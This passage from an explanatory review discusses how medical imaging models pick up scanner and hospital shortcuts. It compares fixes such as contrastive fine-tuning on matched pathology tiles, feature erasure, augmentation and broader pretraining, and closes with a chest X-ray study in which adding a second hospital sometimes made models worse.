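where $SO$ counts similar images that show the same class but come from another centre, and $OS$ counts those that show another class but come from the same centre. Unlike the ratio that De Jong and colleagues used, it ignores neighbours that share both. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The largest change was for a model called Phikon-v2 on slides of lymph nodes, where the index rose from 0.02 to 0.70. Before fine-tuning, then, nearly all the neighbours that this index counts had the right hospital and the wrong diagnosis.

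Those slides also help to distinguish the scanner's effect from other differences between hospitals. They came from five Dutch centres, three of which used the same type of scanner. In the original features, slides from these three centres formed one cluster, and each of the other two centres formed its own. If differences in staining or surgery between hospitals had caused the clustering, there would more likely have been five clusters. After fine-tuning, slides from different centres mixed and grouped by whether they contained cancer, although none of the five centres had contributed to the fine-tuning.

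The models' average score on 63 ordinary slide-level tasks, including grading and predicting mutations, also rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6. If the scanner and disease features had been as entangled as Luu and Tuchinov describe for brain MRI, the score would probably have fallen. However, other researchers can't easily check the result. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that, as of September 2026, the earlier paper disclosed neither its training data nor its training objective.

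### Fine-tuning on matched tiles

ScanGen added a small network after a frozen foundation model and trained it with mutation labels. SPECTRA, the newer paper's method, needs no labels and changes the foundation model itself by inserting small trainable parts called LoRA adapters. These hold less than 5% of the model's weights, and the rest stay fixed.

Training uses PLISM, where software has aligned the images so that tile $i$ shows the same place under every combination of scanner and stain. At each step, the method takes 900 places under two combinations. For each tile from the first combination, the model has to pick out the matching tile among the 900 from the second. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between tile $i$ under the first combination and tile $j$ under the second, the loss is, apart from some weighting,

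$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{900}\sum_{i=1}^{900}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{900}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.07.$$

All 900 candidates share one scanner and one stain, so recognising the scanner or stain doesn't help find the match. Suppose the matching tile has a similarity of 0.9 and every other tile 0.5. The match then gets a probability of only 25%, because there are 899 other tiles, and training continues to lower their similarity.

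The researchers kept two scanners and three stains out of training. They then tested whether the seven fine-tuned models could match tiles between two unseen scanner-stain combinations, choosing from 256 candidates. When only the scanner changed, the models found the matching tile at least 99% of the time, up from 75–98% before fine-tuning. When only the stain changed, they found it 88–93% of the time, up from 56–83%. The tissue was the same as in training, so the test covers new scanners and stains but not new patients.

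The robustness index rose for all seven models, by 0.05 to 0.37, but that gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. The average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks, which is more independent evidence, rose by 0.009 to 0.038. However, calibration got worse for four of the seven models, as measured by average ECE, and for three of them the increase in ECE exceeded the variation between training runs. Making features more stable across scanners therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier built on them gives better-calibrated probabilities.

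Accuracy also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons on one set of tumour images from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive. The average drop in those 20 was five percentage points. In TCGA, the hospital that supplied a specimen can be a clue to the type of cancer, so accuracy may have fallen because the models lost this shortcut. But they may also have lost useful biological information. The two stains in a matched pair come from neighbouring slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells, so the training can penalise the model for responding to real differences.

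### Why erasure failed in one field and fine-tuning worked in another

Paired data probably explain some of the difference. In PLISM, a researcher can compare how different scanners image the same tissue. In the brain MRI collections, each dataset has its own patients, diseases and processing, so a method given only the dataset's name can't separate the differences caused by the device from the others. Luu and Tuchinov mention another method, FEATMAP, that successfully corrected features when it had scans of the same people.

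Pairing can't be the whole explanation, because Sharma and Tapadiva's corrections improved blood cell classification without pairing. The gains were small, so shifted averages explain some of the problem but not most of it.

Results also depend on the task. In the brain scans, centring helped some features predict sex but not the sequence, and neither test used paired scans. In pathology, *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading* (2026) used linear probes on the foundation model UNI to grade how strongly tumours stained for three proteins. Without correction, macro-F1 on data from another source ranged from 0.36 for HER2 to 0.82 for TROP2. Swapping the training and test sources raised the HER2 score to 0.56.

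The pathology and brain studies also differ in the type of shift and in the repair. Rescanning a slide changes only the device, but another brain MRI dataset can differ in nearly every respect. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, whereas the four erasure methods edit only its output. A fairer comparison would measure direction consistency on travelling-heads data such as ON-Harmony, in which the same volunteers are scanned on different scanners. If the directions that separate the MRI sequences still disagreed between scanners, the scanners or their settings would have to be the cause.

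### Working with only one source

Many hospitals have neither paired images nor data from elsewhere, but they can use augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. In the toy model, suppose we add a copy of every image with the brightness changed from $b=1$ to $b=5$. The best predictions now require both $w+c=-2$ and $5w+c=-2$, so $w=0$ and $c=-2$, which removes the harmful dependence on brightness. Altering some other property, such as sharpness, would leave $w$ undetermined.

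Augmentation thus works to the extent that people correctly guess how the next source will differ. Changing colours and stains improved agreement between scanners in SCORPION, while adding random noise didn't help Guo and colleagues' networks. The SPECTRA paper notes that altering the stain doesn't reproduce differences in optics, resolution or compression, and can train a model to ignore colours that matter for the diagnosis.

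*Single-source domain generalisation* methods train on one source and aim to work on unseen ones. Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta (2026), in *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments*, argue that such methods do poorly on rare classes because altered copies of a few examples don't show how varied the class is. They added expert knowledge instead, and used functional MRI to find where epileptic seizures begin. Software splits each scan into 100 to 200 patterns, only 5–10% of which mark where seizures start. A neural network separated noise from brain activity, and a classifier based on doctors' rules about the location and pattern of activity then identified the seizure patterns.

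The team trained the system at a children's hospital in Phoenix with a Philips scanner and tested it in North Carolina with a Siemens scanner, then did the reverse. The table shows the share of patients classified correctly.

| Method | Trained in Phoenix, tested in North Carolina | Trained in North Carolina, tested in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 64.5% | 61.5% |
| Expert rules only | 83.8% | 50.0% |
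| Both | 90.3% | 75.0% |

The test groups had only 31 and 52 patients. In North Carolina, the combined system was correct for 28 patients and the rules alone for 26, so the network added little there. In Phoenix, the combined system was correct for 39 patients and the rules alone for 26. Expert rules evidently depend on the source too, since the classifier that applies them still has to learn from local data. The patients also differed in age, since those in Phoenix were all children and those in North Carolina were as old as 62, so the scanner may not have caused most of the errors.

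The team's other test compared recordings from different years. A network trained to detect narrowed coronary arteries from 2010 exercise heart recordings was right in 79% of its positive answers and 82% of its negative ones. On 92 patients from 2025, those figures fell to 46% and 49%, no better than guessing. The team blames a change in 2012, when doctors began to refer patients for the confirming test even if their recordings lacked the usual warning sign. A version guided by expert knowledge also got worse, but was still right in 75% of its positive answers and 76% of its negative ones. If the change in referrals caused the drop, using the same equipment in both years would not have protected the original network.

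### Breadth of pretraining

Collecting more varied data can work better than any later correction. Mårtensson and colleagues improved AVRA's performance at a new clinic by training it on scans from more varied sources, but adding only a source similar to the original didn't help. Luu and Tuchinov found a similar pattern in pretraining. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which learned from scans of many organs, beat the untrained network on all ten new datasets, by 0.23 and 0.20 on average. BrainIAC and BrainFM, which learned only from brain scans, didn't do significantly better than the untrained network.

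The design of 3DINO's network can't explain its advantage, because the same network with random weights scored only 0.50. Brightness scaling explains part of it. 3DINO's preprocessing discards a few extreme voxels and sets the brightness range by the darkest and brightest of the rest. Scaling MedicalNet's input the same way raised its accuracy on new datasets from 0.44 to 0.60, a larger gain than any of the four erasure methods achieved. Giving 3DINO the usual scaling lowered its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.62, which was still better than the untrained network's 0.50.

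Luu and Tuchinov suggest that training on scans from many scanners and protocols forces a network to represent contrast in a common way. The evidence comes from only two models of each kind, which also differ in training method and amount of data. Broad pretraining helped with the sequence but barely with sex, for which 3DINO scored 0.65 and the untrained network 0.64. It may teach a network more about the overall look of a scan than about subtle anatomy.

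Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Source Matters* that breadth of subject matter doesn't necessarily protect a model from shortcuts. They compared networks pretrained on ImageNet's varied photographs with networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They fine-tuned both kinds to find lung masses and deliberately created source-label confounding by adding an artefact to the training images with masses. In the test, the artefact appeared only in images without masses.

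On ordinary test images, the two kinds of network did about equally well. On the CT scans with the artefact reversed, they differed greatly:

| Artefact in the CT scans | AUC without the artefact in training | AUC with the artefact in every positive training image |
|---|---|---|
| Small tag, ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Small tag, RadImageNet | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Noise filter, ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.01 |
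| Noise filter, RadImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The noise filter was too weak for people to see, yet the ImageNet network relied on it so heavily that it ranked almost every healthy image above almost every image with a mass. RadImageNet pretraining reduced the reliance but didn't remove it, and it gave no protection against noise added to chest X-rays, which RadImageNet doesn't include. The gap between the two kinds of network was smaller for a more realistic confounder, the patient's sex.

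RadImageNet's medical content may not explain the difference in results. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) points out that the two collections also differ in colour, number of classes and diversity, since RadImageNet's images come from a limited number of patients. The experiment also concerns a background that predicts the label, so it provides little evidence about whether RadImageNet would help when the background is constant.

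### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Adding a hospital to the training data makes the background vary, but it can also make the background predict the disease. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this harms a model, using four chest X-ray collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest) and nine labels. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both networks at both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded each network's accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

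In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), the network trained on two hospitals did worse by this measure. The test included the added hospital, so one would have expected an improvement. When the researchers kept the total number of training images the same, the share rose to 51%.

Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to the difference in disease rates. A collapsed lung, for example, appears in 9.25% of the CheXpert images and 0.31% of the PadChest images, so a network trained on both can lower its training error by recognising CheXpert. This is easy, since another network could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from the other two collections with 99.6% accuracy using only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the middle of each image. A network that relies on recognising the hospital should improve on sick patients from hospitals where the disease is common and healthy patients from hospitals where it is rare,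 and get worse on everyone else. That pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases with a loss.

Confounding may not be the only cause. Adding a hospital with little disease also lowers the share of sick patients in the training set. A network might then predict a lower probability of disease for everyone and miss more sick patients at a fixed threshold, even if it didn't use the patient's hospital to make predictions. This would also help explain why losses tended to be larger when the added hospital had less disease. A hospital could correct that part of the loss by moving the threshold.

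Compton and colleagues balanced the data so that the disease was equally common at both hospitals, by discarding images, typically healthy ones, from the hospital with less disease. Balancing improved 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but only 33 of those 45 then beat training on one hospital. It worsened 26 of the 61 combinations that had helped without balancing, probably because it discarded data. Balancing also raised the overall share of sick patients, so the improvements may not have come from removing the confounding.

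These results are compatible with Zech and colleagues' finding that a network trained on data from two hospitals did best at a third. Compton and colleagues tested only at hospitals that had supplied training data, where a network can use what it has learned about each one. At a third hospital, the network might benefit from more varied training data, but it might also treat the images as if they came from the training hospital they resemble more, and apply that hospital's disease rate.
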